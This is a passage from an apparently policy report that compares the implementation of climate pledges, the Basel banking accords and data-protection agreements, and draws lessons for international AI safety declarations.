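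China, India, Japan and Russia were close to meeting their pledges with policies already in force. The United States had the largest implementation gap of the seven big economies studied, at 28 percent, and the European Union and Brazil were also falling short. But the American, European and Brazilian pledges were much nearer to the 2°C path than those of the other four countries.

UNEP's latest annual estimate, from October 2026, puts emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes. If governments carry out all their new targets, emissions will be 11 to 15 percent lower by 2035. They would need to fall by 24 percent to keep warming below 2°C, and by 45 percent on the path that now comes closest to 1.5°C. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) reports that the world would warm by 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and by 2.6°C if governments kept their pledges. Climate Action Tracker's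 *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November by a group of independent analysts, gives similar figures. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the previous year's figures.

| Projection of warming by 2100 | Policies in force | Pledges met | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 0.3–0.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 0.2°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 0.1°C |

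The implementation gap seems to have shrunk sharply in a year because projected warming under states' pledges rose while the projection for current policies stayed at 2.8°C. The pledges projection rose partly because UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions and partly because the United States left the Paris Agreement, which removed its pledge from the total. UNEP had calculated in advance that the departure would add about 0.1°C to this projection. A state can therefore close its implementation gap by withdrawing its pledge, even if its policies stay the same.

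UNEP now estimates that emissions in 2035 under states' pledges would be 16 billion tonnes above the 1.5°C path. Measured against the previous year's path, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the UNEP review, warned that the smaller number was not a sign of progress. After years of delay, the old path is out of reach, so UNEP had to replace it with one that allows more warming.

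### Easy targets and empty ones

Countries fail to meet their climate commitments in very different ways, which global totals don't show. *Taking stock of the implementation gap in climate policy* (Fransen, Meckling and colleagues, 2023) divides the implementation gap into an adoption gap and an outcome gap, a division that also applies to AI rules. It measures each country's adoption gap as its projected 2030 emissions under current policies minus its target, averaged over 2014 to 2019. The gaps ranged from −84 percent to 85 percent of a country's 2019 emissions.

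A negative gap means that a country was on course to beat its target without further action. These countries were more likely to have targets that Climate Action Tracker rated "critically insufficient", its lowest grade. In 2026, Rogelj likewise noted that countries on track had typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would deliver anyway. Setting a weak target isn't always bad faith. China, for instance, promised in 2025 to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, and analysts cited by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn observed that it tends to set modest targets and then exceed them.

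Countries with positive gaps have promised more than their laws will deliver. They may have hoped to look like leaders, win concessions from other negotiators or bind the next government. Most of the countries that set net-zero targets around the 2021 Glasgow climate conference had not backed them with legislation two years later. The most blatant case in the paper by Fransen and colleagues is Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro pledged net-zero emissions while dismantling forest protection, and emissions surged. Other governments meant what they promised but misjudged what their legislatures would pass.

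The Paris Agreement's cycle of updates was supposed to strengthen weak targets. The NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, tested whether it did. Of 25 countries, 18 were on course to meet their original targets and only 11 their updated ones. That drop is partly a good sign, because harder targets should be harder to meet. But existing policies would already more than meet those 11 updated targets, so the targets gave governments no reason to do more. Almost a quarter of the countries had raised their targets before adopting enough policy to meet the old ones. The institute concluded that raising targets alone widens the "credibility gap" and undermines the agreement.

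Nobody can calculate an outcome gap, the difference between a policy's expected and actual results, until the policy has had time to work. International reviews mostly assume that policies in force will deliver the expected cuts. As a rough substitute, Fransen and colleagues plotted expert ratings of each country's climate policy against later results on emissions, renewable energy and energy use. A substantial number of countries did much better or worse than their ratings suggested. In South Africa, for example, weak administration and industry opposition limited the effect of a carbon tax. Rich countries usually have enough staff to carry out their policies, but polluting industries may have captured the agencies responsible.

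### Why governments fell short

Cost and technology explain only part of the shortfall. According to Carbon Brief's *New climate pledges need ‘quantum leap’ in ambition to deliver Paris goals*, UNEP estimated in 2024 that the world could cut emissions by 54 percent by 2030 for less than $200 a tonne, and concluded that the gap between pledges and policies came from a lack of political support.

Canada is a clear case of a rich, well-run state breaking a binding promise. It ratified Kyoto in December 2002 over the objections of Alberta, the province with most of the country's oil. Its target was to cut emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but successive governments never adopted policies strong enough to reach it. Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who formed a minority government in 2006, opposed the target. In 2007 the opposition parties outvoted them and passed a law requiring the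 government to plan how it would comply. The government published a plan that it acknowledged would miss the target. Campaigners sued, and in 2008 a federal judge ruled that the dispute was for Parliament to settle.

The Conservatives won a majority in May 2011 and announced in December that Canada would leave the protocol. By then its emissions were around 17 percent above the 1990 level. The environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Parliament repealed the 2007 law before the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012. Canada left sixteen days before the first Kyoto period ended, so it never formally missed its target.

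This fits the enforcement explanation, since a capable government withdrew when a clear promise became expensive. But the penalty for non-compliance made matters worse in one respect, because it gave the government a reason to leave that a state missing its Paris target does not have.

The United States has left anyway, because the two main parties disagree about whether to have a climate policy. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol the next year and never asked the Senate to ratify it. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

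At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, Barack Obama offered an emissions target for 2020 based on what a cap-and-trade bill then before Congress could deliver. The coal lobby and others fought the bill, and it failed in the Senate, where a minority could block it. Putnam would call this involuntary defection. Even without the law, American emissions in 2020 were lower than Obama had promised, largely because cheap gas had displaced coal and the pandemic had reduced travel.

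Obama then joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority, and his successors could use the same authority to leave. Donald Trump took the country out in November 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in February 2021, and Trump took it out again in January 2026. Domestic policy also reversed, as Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 and cut many of them back in 2025.

Fossil-fuel producers have a more lasting reason to hold back. The NewClimate Institute found that oil and gas producers, and countries that rely on fossil fuels for growth, tended to leave their targets unchanged or raise them with little effect. The costs of climate policy, like those of rules on frontier models, fall on a few groups, while the benefits are spread widely. Canada has a large oil industry and provinces that control their own resources. In November 2026, Climate Action Tracker listed it with the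 United States and New Zealand as governments rolling back their climate policies.

### What narrowed the gap

The record has also improved since governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Forecasters then expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century, and they now project 2.7 or 2.8°C under current policies.

Much of the progress came from technology. Since 2015, renewable generating capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected, and solar power seven times faster. Climate Action Tracker found that clean electricity met all of the growth in global demand in 2025. Policy helped. Governments that subsidised early solar panels gave manufacturers a reason to make them cheaper, so later governments could cut emissions at lower cost. Subsidies also created companies and workers with an interest in keeping the subsidies in place. This can shift the balance between winners and losers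 that Dai described, but opponents mobilise too, and in some American states business groups got support for renewable energy cut back.

Another candidate is a framework law, which sets a long-term target and a process for reaching it but leaves individual measures to later decisions. Under the British Climate Change Act of 2008, Parliament sets limits on emissions for five-year periods, about twelve years ahead. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends each limit and reports every year on the government's progress, and ministers must reply. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that ministers' plans for meeting the limits were unlawful, and they had to write new ones. The Canadian campaigners had failed to get such a ruling in 2008.

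British emissions have roughly halved since 1990, but much of the fall came from replacing coal with gas in the 1990s and from the decline of heavy industry, so the Climate Change Act 2008 explains only part of it. Parliament can also repeal the Act like any other statute. In October 2025 the Conservative Party, which had governed under the Act for fourteen years, promised to repeal it.

The best evidence on climate laws in general comes from *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020). It covers 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 and estimates how emissions per unit of economic output changed after each new climate law, allowing for other differences between countries and years. Each law lowered this figure by 0.78 percent in its first three years and by 1.79 percent in the longer run. The reductions came mainly from acts of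 parliament and from countries with a strong rule of law. The paper estimates that climate laws saved 38 billion tonnes of CO2 over the whole period, about one year of global emissions.

The method counts a sweeping act and a minor one equally. It also cannot fully rule out the selection effect that troubled research on IMF commitments, since countries that pass many climate laws may also have voters who want cleaner energy. The difference between parliamentary acts and other measures is still suggestive, because acts are harder for a government to undo. Evidence for advisory committees is weaker, and they exist mainly in countries with framework laws, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of the law.

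### Which pledges do experts believe?

Fransen and colleagues found that countries comfortably on track often had weak targets, but experts also find some ambitious pledges credible. For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) surveyed more than 800 people with experience of climate diplomacy and science. Among the pledges of major emitters, respondents rated Europe's as both the most ambitious and the most likely to be kept, and they had less confidence in the American one. The quality of a country's political institutions explained much of the difference.

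Fransen and colleagues acknowledge that the link between ambition and credibility is contested. The two findings are compatible if a government with stable institutions can promise more because it expects its successors to carry on. A weak target is also likely to be met, because it requires almost nothing. However, the survey records opinions, and experts may be generous to governments with good reputations. Europe's emissions will be a better test of whether its promises are credible.

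The survey suggests considering who signed an AI declaration before examining its text. A pledge on incident reporting is more believable from a country where new governments usually keep their predecessors' regulators than from one where each president cancels the previous president's orders.

### Counting emissions and counting safety

All of these comparisons depend on measuring emissions in tonnes. Governments compile their inventories by shared methods, scientists can check the totals against measurements of the atmosphere, and a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Researchers can add up national promises and calculate how far they fall short of the cuts needed to meet a temperature goal. Even so, the estimate of 2025 emissions had a margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes either way, and UNEP could not say whether emissions had risen or fallen since 2024.

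AI safety has no agreed unit of measurement. Governments could count serious incidents, but a country that improved its reporting would then look more dangerous. They could count the tests that models pass, but developers and institutes use different tests. The computing power used to train a model is easy to quantify, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is or how well its developer controls it. Researchers can compare AI laws with each other and with the declarations, much as Eskander and Fankhauser counted climate laws, but they have no equivalent of emissions for checking whether the laws work.

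Some governments now cut emissions to save money, because solar panels became cheaper than many coal plants. Better tools may make testing a frontier AI model cheaper, but a company that holds back a dangerous model still loses the sales, and its rivals may gain them. Some governments have also begun to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, which gives foreign producers a reason to cut emissions whatever their own governments promised. A similar charge on unsafe AI would require a way to measure how unsafe a model is.

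Greenhouse gas emissions are measured in tonnes, so the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) could show that the emissions gap for 2035 fell from 25 to 16 billion tonnes only because the benchmark had changed. AI safety has no such unit, so when governments dropped the plan for common risk thresholds that ministers had made in Seoul in 2024, nobody could measure how much safety they had given up.

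## What happened after the Basel bank accords?

The Basel accords set how much of its own money a bank must have to cover losses. Like the AI declarations, and unlike the Kyoto and Paris climate treaties, they are soft law that no state ratifies. Even so, every large financial centre has written most of them into binding rules, and more than 100 countries apply some version. They are probably the best evidence that a promise without legal force can change national law, and there is a detailed record of which parts governments have left out.

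### From an agreed standard to a national rule

Central bank governors from the Group of Ten industrial countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after a German bank, Herstatt, collapsed and left foreign banks unpaid for currency trades. The Committee now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or supervisors rather than finance ministries. Ortino explains in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* that the Committee is not an international organisation and its charter is not a treaty. The charter states that the Committee's "decisions do not have legal force". A country that departs from a standard faces no legal penalty, which helps domestic interests to win when the country writes its own rule.

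The Basel Committee's members negotiate a standard by consensus, after long consultation with banks, and agree on a date for putting it into force. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies then publish a draft rule, take comments and vote on a final version, without a vote in Congress. In the European Union, the main rules are legislation, so the European Parliament and the national governments must both pass them. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, writes most of the rules itself. An American or British official can therefore agree to a standard in Basel and then help write the rule at home, whereas a minister who signs an AI declaration usually can't turn it into a rule alone.

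The core of the accords is one ratio:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each loan by a percentage that reflects the loan's risk, then adding up the results. The first accord used 0 percent for the government bonds of rich countries, 50 percent for home mortgages and 100 percent for loans to companies. A bank with €100m of each had risk-weighted assets of €150m and needed capital equal to 8 percent of that, or €12m.

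Countries usually make exceptions through the risk weights. Under the international standard, a European bank that has lent €100m to small businesses at a weight of 100 percent needs €8m of capital. Since 2014 EU law has multiplied that requirement by 0.7619, which lowers it to about €6.1m. This discount now covers the first €2.5m that each small business owes the bank, and a factor of 0.85 applies above that.

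After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee added a buffer of 2.5 percentage points to the 8 percent minimum capital requirement. European legislators cancelled the increase for loans to small firms by multiplying the risk-weighted value of those loans by 0.7619, which is 8 divided by 10.5. Risk-weighted loans of €100m therefore count as €76.19m, and 10.5 percent of that is €8m. In 2016 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, found no evidence that the discount had encouraged banks to lend more to small firms than to large ones. Legislators widened the discount three years later.

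An exception like this is hard to spot from outside. The European bank can report the same 8 percent ratio on those loans as a bank elsewhere while holding a quarter less capital against them.

### Whose problem did the first accord solve?

The Basel Committee had existed for fourteen years before it agreed on a capital standard, and a dispute over competition between banks did much to produce the agreement. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress told American regulators to raise banks' capital and to press other governments to do the same. American banks objected that their Japanese rivals held far less capital. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so a bank that needs less shareholder money can lend at lower rates. British regulators and banks had similar worries.

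In January 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom announced a joint standard, which they could have applied to foreign banks in London and New York. This gave the other members, including Japan, a strong reason to agree on a common text, and the Committee published the first accord, Basel I, in July 1988. Japan's negotiators won a concession that let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital.

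Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians had promoted the accord largely to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. That may overstate how unified the motive was, since regulators also worried about bank failures. But the two aims were compatible, because a standard can reduce risk while mainly burdening its proposer's competitors. People will suspect a similar commercial motive behind any AI standard that the leading American developers already meet and others do not.

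Ortino finds an inherent conflict in the Basel Committee's work. Its stated aim is financial stability, but its members also want to protect their own banks, and the resulting compromises weaken the standards.

### Graded by one's peers

For its first decades the Committee let members carry out its standards as they saw fit. In 2012 it set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. *Basel Committee at 50* (Das and Byres 2024), co-written by a former head of the Committee's secretariat, describes the programme as a big departure because members had never faced a peer review there before. Some members resisted, arguing that the assessments were too mechanical or that the standards did not suit their financial systems.

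Officials from other member jurisdictions compare a country's published rules with the standard, component by component, and discuss the differences with its regulators and some of its banks. Each component receives one of four grades:

- "Compliant" means that the rules meet all the minimum provisions.
- "Largely compliant" means that they miss only minor ones.
- "Materially non-compliant" applies, for example, where they fail to satisfy key provisions. The Committee renamed this grade "partially non-compliant" in October 2025.
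- "Non-compliant" is the lowest grade.

The assessors then choose an overall grade and publish the report. The Committee cannot fine anyone.

On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published its reports on the two largest banking markets, *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*.

| Grade | EU components | US components |
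|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The columns are similar, so the overall grades depended on how much the assessors thought each failing mattered. The EU's worst mark was for its rules on derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows something else, such as an interest rate. Banks are supposed to have capital against the risk that the other party's finances deteriorate, but the EU had exempted trades with certain customers. The EU's second failing was in its rules for banks that calculate risk weights with their own models, partly because of how it treated loans to small businesses. The two weak spots in the United States were the rules on securitisation (bundling loans into securities) and the standard method for trading risk.

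The programme did change many rules. According to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, assessors had covered every member's capital rules by December 2016 and found more than 1,000 deviations, most of which members corrected during the assessment. A later round on a liquidity rule found more than 200 deviations, with much the same result. Regulators who expect a critical report have a good reason to correct their rules first. But a badly drafted definition and the derivatives exemption each count as one deviation, so the total is a poor measure of how much capital the corrections added.

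*Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported that 98 deviations from the Basel standards remained after the assessments. Members had since dealt with most of them, though some members were "dragging their feet".

The EU's two large exceptions are still in force. Removing them would have meant reopening legislation, as the credit-rating agency Fitch pointed out in The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). When the EU did reopen it, in 2024, it kept both. In its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), the European Commission argued in the EU's defence that it applied the standards to all of its 8,000 banks, not only to large international ones. This difference is real, but the assessors look only at the rules for internationally active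 banks, so it did not count in the EU's favour.

The United Kingdom inherited the small-business discount from EU law. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) removes the discount from the main calculation from January 2027. To stop overall capital for these loans from rising, it adds "lending adjustments" to the part of the requirement that supervisors set bank by bank. An assessor of the British risk-weight rules will therefore find one fewer deviation from the Basel standard, although banks will need about as much capital as before.

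### The unfinished part of Basel III

The Committee replaced the first accord with Basel II in 2004 and began Basel III after the 2008 crisis. Every member has carried out the first part of Basel III, which raised the amount and quality of capital banks must hold. Members have been much slower to carry out the second part, which changed how banks calculate risk weights.

The best-known part of the 2017 Basel III reforms is the output floor. Since Basel II, large banks have been allowed to estimate risk weights with their own models, which tend to produce low ones. If a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at €50bn and the standard method gives €100bn, the floor requires the bank to use at least 72.5 percent of the standard figure, or €72.5bn. With a minimum capital requirement of 8 percent, the bank must then hold €5.8bn instead of €4bn.

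The members agreed on this package in December 2017. Federal Financial Analytics' *Banks Emerge Winners From Final Post-Crisis Capital Rules* describes fierce lobbying by the industry before the agreement. The Committee expected no significant increase in capital overall. Karen Shaw Petrou, who runs that Washington consultancy, thought national agencies had accepted the compromise because they all feared a "pell-mell race to the bottom" without one. The Committee later delayed the start date from January 2022 to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

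| | Most of the package | Rules on trading risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed start | January 2023 | January 2023 |
| European Union | January 2025 | January 2027, in a softened form until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for banks' own models |
| United States | Final vote expected in December 2026 | Same vote |

American regulators first proposed their version in 2023. They estimated that it would raise the affected banks' main capital requirement by 16 percent, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports. Bank trade groups campaigned against it and bought television advertisements during American football games. In 2024 the regulators outlined a revision with a 9 percent increase for the biggest banks. After the change of administration they began again, and on 19 March 2026 they published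 a new plan. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the regulators expected the plan and two related proposals to modestly lower total capital in the banking system.

The new plan also rejects the output floor, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026). Reuters reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

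The law firm Debevoise (2026) attributes the new start to "significant backlash" against the 2023 plan. The election also mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the officials who wrote the first plan had already retreated from 16 to 9 percent before the vote.

European and British officials have openly given fear of moving first as their reason for delay. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority delayed its start by a year, citing uncertainty about when other major jurisdictions would act, as well as competitiveness and growth. EU banking law lets the Commission delay the trading rules by up to two years, or soften them for up to three, if other countries depart significantly from the standard. The Commission has used both powers in full. It postponed the rules in 2024 and again in 2025, and in June 2026 it adopted the softened version, subject to a veto by the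 Parliament or the national governments.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) mainly uses a multiplier for each bank that would otherwise need more capital. If a bank needs €1bn for its trading business under the old rules and would need €1.3bn under the new ones, a multiplier of about 0.77 brings the requirement back to €1bn. The Commission also suspended the consequences of a test that shows whether a trading desk's model explains the desk's actual profits and losses, saying that other jurisdictions had made the test non-binding, at least temporarily. Two weeks later the British regulator proposed to extend its own monitoring-only period for the same test from one year to three, according to MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026). The jurisdictions' rules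 are becoming more alike, but they are weaker than the rules agreed in Basel.

The European clause works more as a way out of the agreement than as a threat of retaliation that could hold it together, because it protects European banks and puts little pressure on Washington. In May, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission intended to begin work on lasting changes to the trading rules, again to keep level with the United States.

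Europe did bring in the rest of the package in January 2025, long before the Americans had a final rule, even though the same governments faced the same banks over both parts. The Commission attributes the difference to competition: banks can easily compete across borders in trading, which is a wholesale business, whereas a bakery in Lyon seldom borrows from a bank in New York. Esho (2025), the Committee's outgoing secretary general, adds in the speech *Just get it done* that the trading rules are complex and cover only about 5 percent of a typical bank's risk-weighted assets. Complexity may explain why everyone was slow, but it doesn't explain a multiplier that cancels any increase in capital. Frontier models resemble trading in that developers can easily compete across borders, since they can sell the same model in almost every country at once.

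Esho also gives reason to doubt the industry's forecasts of what the rules would cost. In 2017 the Committee estimated from data supplied by 29 large banks that the package would raise their minimum capital by about 8 percent at the median, and some banks reported increases of 20 to 50 percent. By the end of 2024 the median increase was roughly zero. Esho suspects the estimate fell partly because banks changed their portfolios and partly because they had inflated the early numbers. As secretary general, Esho has an interest in making the rules look cheap, but the figures came from the banks.

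According to the Basel Committee, the whole package was in force in 47 percent of member jurisdictions at the end of September 2026, while the floor and the new rules on credit risk were in force in around 85 percent. The Committee plans to assess the EU's and the United States' new risk-weight rules in 2029, more than eleven years after the deal.

### Adopting the rules without applying them

The Committee acknowledges that all these assessments cover only the text of the rules, not how supervisors apply them or whether any particular bank has enough capital. They therefore measure only the adoption part of the implementation gap. Assessors could identify the EU's exceptions because legislators wrote them into the rules, but they would give the top grade to a country that copied the standard word for word and then ignored it.

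Andrew Walter (2008), in *Governing Finance*, studied this kind of behaviour in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, and called it mock compliance. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, the International Monetary Fund and Western governments pressed the four countries to adopt international standards on bank supervision, accounting and corporate governance. They quickly did so, at least on paper, but their regulators were often lenient with weak banks or enforced the rules selectively. For example, a regulator might adopt a strict definition of a bad loan but let banks count a loan as sound again as soon as they had rescheduled the payments.

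In Walter's explanation, mock compliance is likely where real compliance would be expensive for powerful domestic firms and outsiders find it hard to tell the difference. Countries complied much better with standards on publishing economic data, because anyone could see whether the figures had appeared. A law on testing frontier models meets both conditions, because testing and delay are costly to a few influential companies and outsiders can't easily tell a thorough test from a perfunctory one.

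Many countries outside the Committee have adopted its standards too, though they had no part in writing them. Ortino notes that the standards suit the advanced economies whose officials shape them and that full implementation can be disproportionately costly for poorer countries. In *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (2017) and later work, the political scientists Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz trace this adoption largely to links with other countries. Regulators whose banks want to open branches abroad have to reassure foreign supervisors, and adopting the standards is a recognised way to do so. Regulators also follow their peers in neighbouring countries and want to look competent to investors. Many adopt only the simpler parts and leave out those that need large staffs.

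Countries can adopt the Basel rules for reasons that have little to do with banking risk. A supervisor with thirty staff may then spend them on rules for global banks while local lenders get into trouble, or may enact the rules and not apply them. Kenya and Sierra Leone signed AI texts in 2026, though neither is home to a frontier developer, and they may face a similar choice if a common standard follows.

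### The case against one rulebook

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, objects to harmonising bank rules across countries. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), Romano argues that regulators know too little about financial risk to be confident that any one rule is right. If every country uses the same risk weights, banks everywhere have reason to buy the same assets, and when a weight turns out to be too low, they all lose money together. Different rules would confine a mistake to the countries that made it and let regulators compare the results to see which rules work.

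Before the 2008 crisis, Basel II allowed a security with the highest credit rating to carry a risk weight of 20 percent, even if it consisted of risky mortgages. A bank therefore needed only €1.6m of capital for €100m of such securities, compared with €8m for €100m of ordinary company loans. Ortino quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who judged that the Basel Committee's standards "have, if anything, magnified systemic risks".

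Romano would keep the Basel standards as a default but let a country depart from them. Other members would review each departure and could stop it if they found that it endangered the wider financial system.

Defenders of common rules can reasonably reply that American regulators gave top-rated securities a 20 percent risk weight in their own 2001 rule, and that most American banks had not moved to Basel II when the crisis began. Countries can make the same mistake without a common standard, especially if the same banks are lobbying all of them. Ortino reports that many commentators blame the crisis less on the standards than on patchy implementation. The accords also set minimums, so any country can already try stricter rules.

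The more general reply is that a country that lowers its requirements gains business for its banks, while foreign creditors share the losses if those banks fail. The departures of the past decade also look little like the independent experiments Romano had in mind. The EU's multiplier and the American plan of 2026 both hold down capital requirements, and the EU adopted its multiplier out of concern about the American plan. Governments that copy one another's exemptions end up with uniform rules.

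Romano's argument is stronger for AI in one way, because regulators know even less about which tests reveal a dangerous model than they knew about mortgage risk. But the argument depends on failures being small enough to learn from. If a country chooses the wrong test for a model that can help design a pathogen, another country may suffer first.

### What bank regulators had before they agreed

When the Basel Committee wrote its first accord, every member already had a supervisor that licensed banks, inspected their books and could close them, so signing up meant changing a number in an existing system. Most of the governments that signed AI declarations, including the United Kingdom's, would have to create a supervisor first.

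Banks also had audited accounts and had reported their loans to the authorities for decades, so the Committee could estimate a rule's effect before adopting it and check the estimate afterwards. Loans and capital are both measured in money, so negotiators could bargain over the ratio between them. The risk weights were crude and political, but every negotiator understood what the 8 percent minimum meant, and AI safety has no equivalent measure.

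Governments also had a financial interest in how much capital banks held. They insure deposits and often rescue large banks, so a finance ministry that lets banks hold too little capital may later have to pay for their losses. No government insures an AI developer's customers, and the harm from a dangerous model would probably fall on people who were never customers.

The Basel process is also slow, which matters less in banking than in AI. A company loan in December 2026 is much the same product as in December 2017, when the Committee settled the final package, so the rule for it still fits even though the United States has yet to vote on it. A threshold written for the best AI models of 2023 would already be of little use.

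## What happened after the data-protection agreements?

Bank supervisors could write the Basel standards into their own rulebooks, but privacy rules need legislation almost everywhere, as rules for AI developers do. Data protection is therefore a closer test than banking of whether an international promise can get a parliament to pass a law. Since 1980 governments have tried soft law, a treaty, binding European law and a condition on trade, all based on much the same principles.

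### From guidelines to the GDPR

In 1980 the OECD, then a group of 24 industrial countries, adopted guidelines with eight principles for handling personal data. For example, an organisation should collect data for a stated purpose, keep it accurate and let people see what it holds on them. Several European countries had begun to restrict exports of personal data, which worried American computer companies, so the OECD also asked governments to avoid unnecessary barriers to these transfers. The guidelines are not legally binding. The United States endorsed them, but Congress has never passed a general privacy law.

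In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a data-protection treaty called Convention 108 for signature. A state must have a data-protection law in place by the time the convention binds it. The United Kingdom passed its first such law in 1984 largely because ministers wanted to ratify the convention, fearing that other members would otherwise stop sending data to British companies. States outside Europe may also join, and Argentina, Mexico and Senegal have.

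The EU's 1995 directive required every member state to pass a detailed law and set up an independent regulator by October 1998. Many were late, and in January 2000 the European Commission announced court action against five of the fifteen, including Germany and Ireland. France finished only in 2004. The EU avoided most of this delay with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018. The GDPR could take effect without new national laws because a regulation binds companies directly. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, and the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

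The Council of Europe updated its data-protection treaty in 2018. The new version, Convention 108+, needs 38 ratifications to take effect. Moldova ratified it on 15 May 2026, becoming the 34th state to do so, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The count was still 34 in July, so the treaty was not in force nearly eight years after the first signatures.

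The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* shows that Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom signed on the first day but never ratified. All five already apply the GDPR or a close copy, so ratifying would change little at home. Albania ratified in 2022 but passed its GDPR-style law only in December 2024. Counting ratifications would therefore put Albania ahead of Sweden, even though Sweden has had stricter rules for much longer.

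### How an adequacy decision works

Since 1995 EU law has restricted exports of personal data to countries outside the bloc. The main way for a whole country to escape the restriction is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that the country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. This is a market-access condition, and the process runs as follows:

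1. The Commission examines the country's privacy law, its regulator's independence and powers, the access that police and intelligence agencies have to data, and whether a foreigner can get a remedy in court.
2. The two sides negotiate over the weak points, and the other government changes its law or issues extra rules.
3. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators sit together, gives a non-binding opinion. A committee of member states then votes.
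4. The Commission adopts the decision, and companies can send data to the country as if it were in the EU.
5. The Commission reviews the decision at least every four years. It can amend, suspend or repeal it, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul it.

South Korea had to make a substantial change. It had passed a strict general privacy law in 2011, but its data-protection commission was mostly advisory. The interior ministry and the communications regulator held the powers to investigate and fine, so the country lacked the independent regulator the EU requires, and talks with Brussels stalled. In January 2020 the National Assembly moved these powers to the commission and made it an independent agency. The commission also issued binding rules on how Korean companies must treat European data. Brussels adopted its decision in December 2021, excluding credit records that the Korean financial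 regulator supervises.

The EU's condition was probably only one cause of the Korean reform. The reform also let companies use pseudonymised data (records with names removed or replaced) for statistics and research without consent, a change industry had wanted for years. As at the Bonn summit of 1978, foreign pressure helped a reform that already had supporters at home.

The EU approved transfers of personal data to Japan in January 2019, after Japan wrote special rules for data from Europe. Under those rules, a French customer could ask a Japanese company for records the company planned to delete within six months. Japanese customers had no such right until 2022, when a law passed by the Japanese parliament extended it to everyone.

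When a country has no adequacy decision, its trading partners' companies have to sign standard contracts with each recipient of personal data there and assess the risks of the transfer. In November 2025 the Croatian regulator fined a telecoms company €4.5 million because it had done neither for a contractor in Serbia that could see the records of 847,862 customers (EDPB, 2026). Serbia ratified Convention 108+ in 2020 and has a law modelled on the GDPR, but it has no adequacy decision.

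The condition still applies after a country has met it. The Commission's decisions on the United Kingdom had an expiry date, and when the Commission proposed in 2025 to extend them to December 2031, the EDPB asked it to monitor several changes in Britain, including new powers for ministers over automated decision-making and government notices that require companies to get around encryption. A British minister who wants to loosen privacy law has to consider whether the EU would cut off data transfers.

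### Three deals with the United States

The United States could not meet the test as South Korea did, because it had neither a general privacy law nor a dedicated regulator. In 2000 it agreed with the EU on a substitute called Safe Harbour. American companies publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, could punish those that broke the promise.

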